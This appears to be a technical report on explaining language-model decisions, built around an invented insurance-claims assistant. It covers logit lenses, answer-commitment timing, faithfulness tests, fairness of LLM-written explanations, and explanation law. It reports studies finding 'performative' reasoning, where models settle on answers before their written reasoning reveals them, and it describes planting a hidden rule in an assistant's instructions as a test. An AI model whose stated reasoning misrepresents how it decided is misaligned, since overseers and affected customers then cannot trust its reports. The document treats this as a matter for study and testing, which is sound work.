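LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) · W_U

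The result is the logits the model would have produced if the remaining layers had added nothing. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, the top token just before the assistant's answer might be "the" at layer 12, "Yes" at layer 20, and "No" from layer 27 onward. Layer 27 is then the settling layer, the earliest layer from which the top token no longer changes.

Most tokens settle late. According to *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026), the median token in the open model gpt-oss-20b settles 87% of the way through the layers. *Layer-Level Control of Language Model Execution in Agent Frameworks* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, on 5,000 prompts. The lens's top token matched the model's final choice on 32% of prompts after layer 32, 63% after layer 33, 61% after layer 34 and 78% after layer 35.

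The "Yes" at layer 20 wouldn't prove that the model had at first treated the customer as covered. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a top token, and that information the model uses may never appear as one. The lens also assumes that the middle layers store information in the same format as the last layer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption fails badly for some models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, the logit lens often just returned the input token in more than half of the layers. Their solution, the tuned lens, first translates each layer's activation into the format of the last layer:

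TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ and the list of numbers b_ℓ are learned separately for each layer, while the model itself stays unchanged. Training minimises the average difference between the lens's probabilities q and the model's final probabilities p, measured as

Σ_y p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

with the sum running over all tokens y. The tuned lens predicted the final output much better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions in the activations that most influenced the lens, and found that these tended to have a large influence on the model's output too.

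A better lens usually finds the answer earlier. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the tuned lens made one computation readable about six layers before the logit lens did. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) gives an example from a 32-layer model in which three lenses first identified the same token at layers 16, 20 and 24. The layer at which an answer appears settled therefore depends partly on the lens. Because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, it may also pick up early signs of what later layers will compute. It could then show "No" before the model had done the computation that leads to it.

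### Removing the answer direction

Neither lens shows whether the model uses the information it finds. In May 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested this by removing the direction that corresponds to the answer token:

h̃ = h − α (h · d) d

Here d is the answer token's direction in W_U, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the intervention. Setting α = 1 removes the component along d, while α = 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large.

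They did this at four depths in four models, had the models generate new responses, and counted how often an answer switched between correct and incorrect. The largest effect was in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on ProsQA, a set of planning puzzles, where 10%, 25%, 55% and 30% of answers switched at successive depths. On mathematics problems, the same model switched most often when the change was made halfway through the layers, at 40% of answers. On difficult science questions, no more than 10% of answers switched in any model.

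This is evidence that the answer direction affects the output on some tasks, but not that models settle on an answer at any particular layer. The 55% is 11 of 20 questions, and Li and colleagues reported results only for the strength that changed the answer's probability most. Some responses also became repeated fragments of the answer, so a switch to "incorrect" did not always mean a different decision. Some effect in the last layers is unsurprising because the model uses the same direction to compute the answer's logit.

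Li and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the end of each step of written reasoning, in nine models on seven sets of questions. They checked whether the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30% and whether the text had already stated that answer. The two checks agreed on only 62% of steps. In the most common mismatch, the step hardly changed the answer's probability, often because the model had already settled on an answer.

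The lens can miss an answer the model has already derived, because it predicts the next token, and at the end of a step that token usually starts another sentence. In one example, a model derived that the minimum of an expression was 16, but the probability of "16" rose from 0 to 1 only in the following step, which stated the answer. A more direct test is to interrupt the reasoning and make the model answer.

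### Cutting the reasoning after each sentence

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, published this kind of test in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. Let the model reason and answer as usual, then split the reasoning into n sentences.
2. Keep the first i sentences, add the marker that ends the reasoning, and begin the answer with words such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
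3. Record the model's answer and its probability pᵢ. Do this for every i from 0, which means no reasoning, to n.
4. Calculate the jumps Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. The sentence with the largest jump is the commitment boundary.

For the insurer, the results might look like this (the reasoning and the numbers are invented):

| Last sentence kept | Probability of "No" | Jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | 0.35 | |
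| 1. The customer asks about a burst pipe. | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 2. P1 covers burst pipes. | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| 3. P2 withdraws cover once the home has been empty for over 30 days. | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| 4. The payment record makes no difference. | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 5. The home was empty for 40 days, which is more than 30. | 0.94 | −0.01 |
| 6. So the claim is not covered. | 0.96 | 0.02 |

The boundary is sentence 3. To decide whether the model is confident at a given point, Scalena and colleagues use the midpoint between the first and last probabilities as a threshold:

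τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀) = 0.35 + ½(0.96 − 0.35) = 0.655

All the probabilities from sentence 3 onward are above the threshold, so the answer stayed settled. This check is necessary because the largest jump isn't always the last change.

The table follows the probability of "No" throughout, whereas Scalena and colleagues record the probability of whichever answer is most likely at each point. This lets them identify mid-guesses, which are confident answers that the model later abandons. If the model had given "Yes" a probability of 0.80 after sentence 2, that would have been a mid-guess.

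In this example, the model's answer was settled as "No" two sentences before it wrote the comparison of 40 with 30. It may have made the comparison internally while processing sentence 3, since the 40 was already in the customer's message. Or the mention of an exclusion may have led it to "No" without any comparison. To find out, the insurer could change 40 days to 20 in the message, keep the first three sentences, which don't mention the length of the absence, and force an answer again. If "No" became unlikely, the model was taking the number of days into account by sentence 3.

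The test takes only seven short answers, but the insurer needs the full reasoning and a way to make the model continue from an edited version of it. A commercial service that shows only a summary of the reasoning doesn't allow this.

### Where the boundary falls

Scalena and colleagues tested three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, on two sets of mathematics problems, one of logic puzzles and one of graduate-level science questions. The change was usually abrupt. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The Gemma model often reached its boundary after 13% to 23% of the reasoning, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The median token in gpt-oss-20b settles 87% of the way through the layers, so a model can settle on individual tokens late in its layers and still settle on its answer well before the reasoning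 ends.

A technical problem affects the Gemma figures. The software measures the probability of an answer's first token, so it can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token, as "49" and "420" may. Scalena and colleagues discarded the traces (records of a model's reasoning) where this happened. That removed about 9% of traces overall, but 51 of Gemma's 90 traces on AIME 2025, the harder set of mathematics problems.

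### Traces where the reasoning didn't help

Scalena and colleagues also excluded traces in which the model answered correctly without any reasoning, or in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. The insurer's trace would qualify if "Yes" had been the top answer at the start, since the probability of "No" rose by 0.61. If "No" had started at 0.90, they would have excluded the trace, even though the answer would clearly have been settled before the model wrote anything.

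The data show that the rise is usually abrupt, but not how often reasoning makes a difference, because every remaining trace had to rise by at least 0.5. Across all traces, models probably settle earlier than the reported percentages suggest. The remaining traces also all moved towards the correct answer, so they reveal little about how models settle on wrong ones.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a similar test but kept the traces where reasoning made no difference. With Qwen3-4B, the forced answer changed at least once in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. That average includes all of the reasoning in cases where the answer never changed.

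These figures depend on the mix of tasks. The answer changed in about half of the multiple-choice questions but almost never when the model was choosing which software tool to call. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the answer switched and quickly switched back about three times per trace, so Datta and colleagues also used a stricter rule that accepts a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences.

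Reasoning can have an effect even when it doesn't change the answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a model's immediate answer to forecasting questions matched its most common answer after reasoning 67% of the time. The reasoning mostly raised the probability of the leading answer, which matters to anyone who relies on the model's confidence.

Models can also settle early on wrong answers. In *Concise-9B* (2026), 59% of the reasoning in traces that ended wrong came after the answer was fixed, compared with 65% to 67% in traces that ended right. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) found that when a model that handles images and text answered wrongly, it had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint of its reasoning about a third of the time.

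### Timing the decision to the token

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the timing more finely, using questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even. Qwen3-4B had to write a few lines and end with a verdict. After every token, the researchers calculated

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

where each P is the probability that the model would continue with that verdict. They counted the model as settled once δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 88%, and no longer changed sides. On average this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. In the basic version of the task, the verdict came at about token 43, so the model had settled around token 26.

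In eight cases the model had settled in advance on a wrong answer, so δ indicates what the model will say, not whether it is right. The researchers could shift δ by changing the activations, but this didn't reliably change the verdict, which is a reason to treat δ as a sign that the model has settled rather than as the mechanism that determines the answer. The tasks were very simple, and a real policy question would probably give less regular results.

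### Corrupting the numbers

If the answer is settled at the boundary, errors introduced after it should do less damage than errors introduced before it. Scalena and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025. In one condition, they kept only the reasoning up to the boundary and shifted some of its numbers by between 1 and 5. In the other, they kept all of the reasoning and altered only numbers after the boundary. They then forced an answer:

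| Numbers altered | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The difference is large, but the later sentences still had an effect: when half of their numbers were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs. The model was evidently still processing these sentences, although in the original run they had only repeated or confirmed what came before.

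The comparison is also somewhat uneven. When errors came after the boundary, the earlier sentences still contained the correct numbers, but when errors came before it, the model had to answer immediately and had no chance to detect a mistake.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, interrupted a 1.5-billion-parameter model at 90 points where it already had the correct answer, and inserted a sentence claiming that it had made an error and that the answer was something else. The model was correct only 32% of the time when they made it answer immediately, but 94% of the time when they let it continue reasoning, about as often as without the false sentence.

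A forced answer therefore reveals what the model would say if it stopped now, which may differ from what it would say after continuing. Zhou, Rong and Lin express the benefit of continuing as

P(final answer correct) − P(forced answer correct)

This figure was about 61 percentage points after the false sentence. It was −3.6 percentage points at 379 places where the model had a correct answer and nobody had interfered, because the model occasionally changed from the right answer to a wrong one as it continued. At 348 of those places, all four new continuations kept the correct answer.

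Forcing an answer can also fail. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that some models continue reasoning in the part of the reply reserved for the answer when they are cut off very early. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes such replies, since an answer that follows more calculation doesn't show what the model could have answered when it was cut off. Even when the model does answer immediately, the added words push it towards an answer it might otherwise have kept considering.

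### Task difficulty and model family

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that whether a model settles on its answer early depends strongly on the difficulty of the task. They used two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from part of the reasoning: training a small classifier on the model's activations, making the model answer immediately, and having another language model read only the text. If the first two succeed well before the third, the model has settled on an answer without revealing it in the text. They call such reasoning performative.

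They compared how quickly the classifier and the text reader improved as the reasoning went on. A difference near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU, whose questions mostly require recalling facts, and 0.012 on the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

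Scalena and colleagues concluded instead that model family matters more than the task. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, and Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning on those questions. The exclusion also made the remaining questions more alike in difficulty, so differences between models stood out more. Even so, the boundary for gpt-oss-20b ranged from 43% to 68% across datasets, a considerable effect of the task. In Boppana and colleagues' results, the two models were similar on MMLU but far apart on GPQA-Diamond. Both factors matter, so an insurer would have to test its own model on its own questions.

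An explanation can't rely on the wording of the reasoning to show when the answer was settled. In Boppana and colleagues' data, backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the classifier's prediction also changed substantially, but they didn't consistently coincide with those changes. Scalena and colleagues found that words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the boundary as before it. A "wait" may indicate that the question was difficult for the model, but not that the answer is still open.

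### What later sentences are good for

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They caution that this applies only to the forced answer. The later sentences might still affect the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions.

They can also correct mistakes, as the experiment with the false sentence shows. Li and colleagues tested this by instructing models, once they had finished reasoning, to verify each step. The accuracy of Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 27.5% to 77.5% on 40 logic problems, but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 87.5% to 65% on a different set. Li and colleagues suggest that verification helps when a model is weakly committed to its answer and can do harm when it is strongly committed.

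Sentence 5 made no difference to this customer's answer, but it could change another's. Suppose a customer was away for 20 days and the model again leaned towards "No" as soon as it wrote down the exclusion. Comparing 20 with 30 in the next sentences might change the answer to "Yes". If the insurer had shortened the reasoning to save money because sentence 5 was redundant for the first customer, it would wrongly refuse the second. Before removing such a sentence, the insurer should run the truncation test on customers on both sides of the limit.

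## Checking an explanation and fitting it to the person who asked

By now the insurer could have several explanations of the same "No", such as scores for the parts of the message, a list of passages, an attribution graph and a paragraph the assistant wrote about itself. Some of them may conflict, and all of them may sound reasonable. To decide which to believe, the insurer has to derive predictions from each and test them with experiments.

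Madsen and colleagues build this into agreement, the first of their two conditions for faithfulness. For every intervention in a stated set (deleting sentences, for example), agreement requires that

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change in the output's logit, Δ̂ is the change that the explanation predicts, and ξ is the tolerance. The other condition, validity, is that the model's training covered interventions of that kind.

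### Planting a known cause

The insurer can test an explanation method by planting the cause of an answer, because it then knows what a correct explanation has to contain. For example, it could add "refuse any claim that mentions a neighbour" to the assistant's standing instructions and submit a message from a customer who was away for five days and whose neighbour noticed the burst pipe. Suppose the assistant answers "No", but answers "Yes" when the insurer deletes either the instruction or the mention of the neighbour. The "No" then depends on both, so a method that gives its highest score to the burst pipe has failed. The insurer has to try the deletions before judging the method because the assistant may ignore the planted instruction, and an explanation that leaves it out would then be correct.

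Cohen-Wang and colleagues did something similar when they hid instructions in documents for ContextCite to find. For tables, researchers can generate artificial data from a formula they wrote themselves. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods this way and found that none was best under all conditions, so an insurer would do better to test methods on its own kind of data than to choose one by reputation. However, the formula describes the data, and a model trained on that data may have learned something else, so a score that departs from the formula could still be true of the model.

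Passing this check shows that a method can find one strong cause. Real causes are often weaker and overlap, like P2 and P4.

### Randomising the model

Replacing a model's parameters with random numbers destroys everything it learned, so its explanations should change completely. If the same words stay highlighted, the highlights come from the text or the method and reveal nothing about the trained model. The trained and randomized models respond differently to interventions, so one set of scores can't correctly describe both.

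Some popular methods do badly here. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which small classifiers found grammatical information in randomised embeddings with high accuracy. They also cite 2026 work by Korznikov and others in which random baselines matched fully trained sparse autoencoders on two common tests. The second result also casts doubt on the tests, since a feature could evidently do well on them even if training had discovered nothing.

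An insurer can't randomise a model it rents, but it can instruct the assistant to refuse every claim, whatever the facts. Deleting "We were away for 40 days" would then not change the answer. An explanation that still gave this sentence a high score would be describing what a reader expects to matter.

### Removing the highest-ranked parts

The most common check removes the parts with the highest scores and compares the effect with that of removing random parts of similar length. Suppose the insurer divides the message and the retrieved passages into twelve parts. A deletion-based method ranks "We were away for 40 days" and "a pipe burst" highest. An attention-based method picks "we have always paid on time" and the phone number for claims. The results are invented:

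| Parts removed | Log-odds of "No" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | |
| Top two from the deletion-based method | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| Top two from the attention-based method | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Two random parts, average of 20 draws | 1.9 | 1.1 |

The attention-based method fails because deleting the parts it selects changes the output less than deleting random parts. The comparison with random parts is necessary because any deletion can make the text less natural, which can itself change the output.

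The deletion-based method passes, but the test is fairly easy to pass. Removing the 40 days alone lowers the log-odds by 4, so a method that chose the 40 days and the phone number would have passed too. Removing one part at a time, in order of rank, would distinguish the two methods. A good explanation can also fail the test if its highest-ranked part has a duplicate, as P2 does in P4.

The reverse test keeps only the top-ranked parts and checks whether the answer stays the same. P2 might pass this test even though removing P2 did not change the answer, which would suggest that another passage contains the same information.

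### Rerunning the explanation

Methods that sample, such as LIME and approximate Shapley values, can give different scores each time they run. The definition of agreement limits how much variation is acceptable, because two predictions for the same intervention can't both satisfy it if they differ by more than 2ξ. Suppose that two runs predict drops of 4.0 and 1.5 from deleting the same sentence, and the tolerance ξ is 1. The predictions differ by 2.5, so the actual drop can't be within 1 of both, and at least one prediction is wrong.

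More samples usually reduce this variation. They don't help if the insurer retrains its claims-ranking model, because equally accurate models can use different internal mechanisms and produce contradictory explanations of the same output. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model. A customer whose explanation changed after a routine update could reasonably ask how much of the explanation was due to chance.

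Stability is also easy to achieve without faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the first sentence would be perfectly stable.

### Predicting new interventions

The most direct test of agreement uses interventions that played no part in producing the explanation. For the three parts of the customer's message, leave-one-out gave scores of 4, 2 and 0, and Shapley values gave 3, 1 and 0. Adding up the scores of the deleted parts gives these predictions:

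| Parts deleted | Actual drop | Leave-one-out predicts | Shapley values predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40 days) | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B (burst pipe) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C (payments) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A and C | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 |

With a tolerance of 1, the Shapley values satisfy agreement for every row, while leave-one-out misses by 2 when both A and B are removed. If the test includes only single deletions, leave-one-out is exact because those deletions produced its scores. The Shapley calculation used all the combinations in the table, so a new test needs another kind of change.

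The obvious test is to change the length of the absence, but neither set of scores predicts what would happen then. The statement "the assistant applied the 30-day limit" does, and it also predicts what happens when the insurer edits the limit in the passages. An explanation that makes such predictions can be shown to be wrong in more ways, so passing the tests is better evidence for it.

| Check | What a failure looks like | What it reveals about agreement |
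|---|---|---|
| Planted cause | The known cause gets a low score | Whether the method finds one known effect |
| Randomised model | The scores hardly change | Whether the scores depend on what the model learned |
| Removal | Top-ranked parts matter no more than random ones | Whether the ranking is roughly right |
| Rerun | Predictions differ by more than 2ξ | Whether at least one run must be wrong |
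| New interventions | Predictions miss by more than ξ | Whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour |

The table has no row for validity, because an experiment can show how a model responds to blanked-out text but not whether its training prepared it for such text. Someone with access to the training process can look this up, but an insurer that rents its model can only keep its edits close to the messages customers actually send.

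Madsen and colleagues conclude that gradients, classifiers on activations, sparse autoencoders and written reasoning fall short on agreement, and that methods based on blanking fall short on validity. They object to the lack of a guarantee but accept that each method can succeed in principle, so an individual explanation may still pass the checks.

An explanation can also give accurate scores for concepts with misleading labels. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. Its score may correctly predict what happens when someone removes the concept, but a reader would not suspect from the label that gender was involved. The researchers therefore also require that a concept's description match what it encodes, and that the named concepts account for a stated share of the output.

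### Whether an explanation improves decisions

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) point out in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* that most loan applicants can't use a SHAP score of +0.135. One solution is to have a language model turn the scores into a short story about the decision. The paper cites earlier research by Martens and others in which both lay users and experts preferred such stories and found them much easier to understand. But people may like and understand a story without making better decisions because of it.

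To test that, a study has to include cases in which the AI is wrong. Suppose claims handlers review 100 of the assistant's answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. One group sees explanations and the other doesn't. A handler who rejects a wrong answer makes the correct decision, and one who rejects a right answer makes a mistake. The results are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
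|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct final decisions | 74 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

Explanations improve the total because the handlers overrule fewer right answers. They also increase unwarranted reliance, since the handlers accept 16 wrong answers instead of 10. Reporting only the last row would hide this increase. The benefit depends on the assistant being right most of the time. If half of its answers were wrong and the handlers accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, explanations would reduce correct decisions from 65 to about 58 in 100.

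### Developers, auditors and customers

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes of an explanation. Justification concerns whether an organisation should use a model at all. Recourse tells a person what to change to get a better result next time. Contestability gives a person grounds to demand that the organisation review or revoke a decision it has made.

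Developers mainly want explanations so they can fix the system, a purpose this list doesn't cover. For the refused claim, the developer needs to know that the splitting program separated the inspection exception from its rule and that the reranker then gave the exception a score of 0.41, though these details would mean little to the customer.

An auditor is mostly concerned with justification, and one refusal is weak evidence about that. The auditor needs results from many customers to see how often the answer switches at the limit, how often the assistant cites a passage it didn't use, and whether refusals differ between groups. The auditor should also choose some of the cases and run the tests independently, because the insurer has an interest in presenting its best examples.

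The customer may want both recourse and grounds to contest, and these can conflict. "Next time, have someone inspect your home every week" is useful advice, but it implies the refusal was right. If someone did inspect the home during the 40 days, the customer needs to know about the exception now, while the claim is still open.

### Explanations that differ between social groups

In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether stories written by language models were equally good for everyone. They trained models on four datasets, covering loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions, and selected 100 unfavourable decisions from each. Five language models then turned each decision's three largest SHAP scores and the person's profile into a story. The trained models didn't use protected attributes such as sex, race and health, but the story prompts either disclosed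 these attributes, withheld them or replaced one with a different value.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly described whether a feature had helped or harmed the person 98.6% of the time, but GPT-4o mini did so only 71.2% of the time. In most errors, a model described something in the person's favour as a reason for refusal. In the promotions data, for example, one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 stories. More women than men had this much experience, so GPT-4o mini correctly described whether the most important feature had helped or harmed the employee for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding the employee's sex doesn't prevent this kind of error, because the amount of experience triggers it.

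Other differences came from the attributes themselves. When the prompt disclosed race, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38% of non-white law school applicants that their race or other protected attributes had played no role, compared with 12% of white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate fell to 10%. These disclaimers took up part of a 250-word limit. Stories for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt disclosed race, and 28.0% when it didn't.

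The two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups when the prompt withheld protected attributes, though samples of 100 could miss small differences. Current models probably make fewer factual errors than the ones tested, but they may still produce the disclaimers, which came mostly from the model that was best at describing directions. The study measured accuracy against the SHAP scores, and the impossibility theorems imply that a story could report these scores perfectly and still mislead a reader about what would happen if a feature changed. It is not yet known whether the differences between groups affect how people understand or contest decisions.

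### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 on what people can demand under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian court that referred the case said the information she later received showed a very good credit standing, the opposite of the actual result.

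The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse a failure to explain it. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain why the actual assessment differed from the one it had shown her.

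The right exists so that people can express their view and contest the decision. That is a good reason to read "actually applied" as requiring a faithful explanation, since a customer can't effectively contest a decision if the reasons they are given played no part in it. But the judgment doesn't set a test for faithfulness or specify how much error is acceptable.

A company can't refuse to explain an output simply by claiming a trade secret. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the company must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

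This right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A refused insurance claim could qualify if nobody at the insurer reviewed it, but a general answer about what the policy covers probably wouldn't.

### Article 86 and US credit rules

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in certain decisions and of the main elements of those decisions. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the article, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

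It is unclear whether people can use this right before 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places it in Chapter IX, and under *Article 113* the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules in Chapter III that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk will apply only from 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* attributes this delay to the AI Omnibus, the recent amendment to the Act. The right therefore seems to have taken effect before the classification it depends on.

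Even after that, Article 86 may not cover every use in the Annex, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Górski (2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*) argues that this excludes credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive has its own right to an explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues treat credit scoring as covered by Article 86. The dispute may matter little to borrowers because, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the directive's right has applied since 20 November 2026 and requires only that automated processing was involved. *The Hollow Explanation* also lists life and health insurance among the Annex III uses, but only for assessing risk and setting prices, so a refused home insurance claim would fall outside that category.

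US law gives people no general right to an explanation. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that a lender couldn't avoid this duty by arguing that its model was too complex to explain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the bureau withdrew them on 12 May 2025, but the duty in the Act remains. It also reports that a Colorado law, SB 26-189, will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

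### The "hollow explanation" criticism

SmarterArticles calls an explanation hollow if it satisfies the law but is almost useless to the person who receives it. Górski similarly describes much of the technical explanation in credit scoring as "regulatory fiction". For example, if a lender tells an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, the applicant still doesn't know whether the lender was allowed to use age or whether the rejection was justified. Górski wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

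The clause about empty homes is more useful to the insurance customer than a score. But a company can write a good legal justification for a decision it reached in some other way, much as a model can attach P2 to an answer it produced from memory, so the customer would also need a faithful explanation.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that popular explanation methods can't show that a decision was wrong, even when they describe the model accurately. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns €30,000, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved them at €30,100. If people this similar should be treated alike, one of the two decisions must be wrong. But the mistake could be the hypothetical approval, in which case the refusal was correct.

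They prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model nearly always makes the same decision. If LIME shows that a higher income lowers someone's chance of a loan, the model's probabilities are probably wrong for some similar applicants, but its decisions could still be right for all of them. The proofs assume that the person's intuition about income is correct, so real cases may be worse.

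Freiesleben and colleagues propose evidence of other kinds:

- **Wrong data.** The customer was away for 28 days and the insurer recorded 40.
- **Overruling evidence.** Someone inspected the home every week, which the assistant didn't consider.
- **Predictive multiplicity.** Equally good models disagree about the same person.

For multiplicity, they give a lower bound on the probability that a model picked at random from the equally good ones decides wrongly:

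θ = min(share that refuse, share that approve)

If seven of ten such models refuse an applicant and three approve, θ is 0.3, because three models are wrong if refusal is correct and seven are wrong if approval is correct. Ten models are a small sample, so 0.3 is only an estimate. The estimate also doesn't show which decision is correct, so it seems a better reason to review the refusal than to reverse it. The other two kinds of evidence can settle the insurance claim directly, because the policy determines the right answer once the facts are known.

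Huang and Grote defend a larger role for counterfactuals. They require a counterfactual to provide only enough evidence of a possible error to trigger a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision. If an employer's model would have offered an applicant an interview had the applicant been white, with everything else unchanged, that is a strong reason to review the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set discrimination aside, so the two positions are largely compatible.

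Huang and Grote, however, think the usual practice is inadequate because many counterfactuals can be true of one decision, and a company can choose the one least useful to the person contesting it. Checking every combination of protected attributes also quickly becomes impractical, since three attributes with one alternative value each already give seven combinations. Huang and Grote suggest letting people submit a limited number of their own counterfactuals, and Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar access. A customer could then test 28 days without relying on the insurer to think of it.

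### What the customer should receive

A short explanation for the customer might read as follows, with invented test results:

> From what you have told us, your policy does not cover this damage. It covers burst pipes, but not once the home has been empty for more than 30 days, and you told us you were away for 40. The limit is 60 days if someone inspected the home at least once a week, but the AI system that answered you did not take this into account. If someone did inspect your home, or if 40 days is wrong, please tell us and a member of staff will look at your claim again. We tested the system by changing your message. It answered "Yes" for an absence of 29 days and "No" for 31. Removing the sentence about your payments did not change its answer.

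The customer can check the terms in the first two paragraphs against the policy, and knows better than the insurer how long the home was empty and whether anyone inspected it. The insurer should include the last paragraph only if it has run the tests and kept the records, because the customer can't check those results.

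## What commercial explanation tools deliver

The insurer could buy a tool instead of running all these tests itself, but products sold as "explainability" show different things. Some show only that a passage was present in the prompt. Others check whether the passage supports the answer, and a few try to measure whether the answer depends on it. A buyer can rarely tell which from the product's name, so they have to find out how the tool produces its results.

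### Cloud explanation services

The large cloud companies built their explanation services mainly for models that score the rows of a table or classify text and images. These services would suit the insurer's claims-ranking model better than its assistant.

Amazon SageMaker Clarify computes SHAP values. According to Amazon Web Services' *Model Explainability*, Clarify uses the same algorithm for tables, text and images, and can return an explanation with each prediction. It also draws partial dependence plots, which show how the predicted outcome changes as one column varies.

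Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* lists three scoring methods: sampled Shapley values, integrated gradients, and XRAI, which adds up integrated-gradients scores over regions of an image. The service can also return the training examples whose embeddings are most similar to the input's. Google suggests choosing the layer that supplies the embeddings by trying a few and keeping one whose examples match the right class or look sensible. This favors examples that look plausible, but a similar example may not have influenced the model at all.

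According to Microsoft, its responsible AI dashboard trains a second model to imitate the model being explained, and then explains the second model. The second model is a type of decision-tree model for which SHAP values are quick to compute. Even SHAP values that are exactly right for the second model can be wrong for the original. If the two models gave the same result on 95% of claims, a disputed claim could still be among the other 5%, so a buyer should at least check that they give the same result on the claim in question.

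The dashboard also searches for the smallest changes that would reverse a prediction. In Microsoft's example, an applicant named Taylor would have got a loan if Taylor had earned $10,000 more a year and had two fewer credit cards. The dashboard accepts only tabular data and only models in the format of scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library. Microsoft lists separate methods for text classifiers and images.

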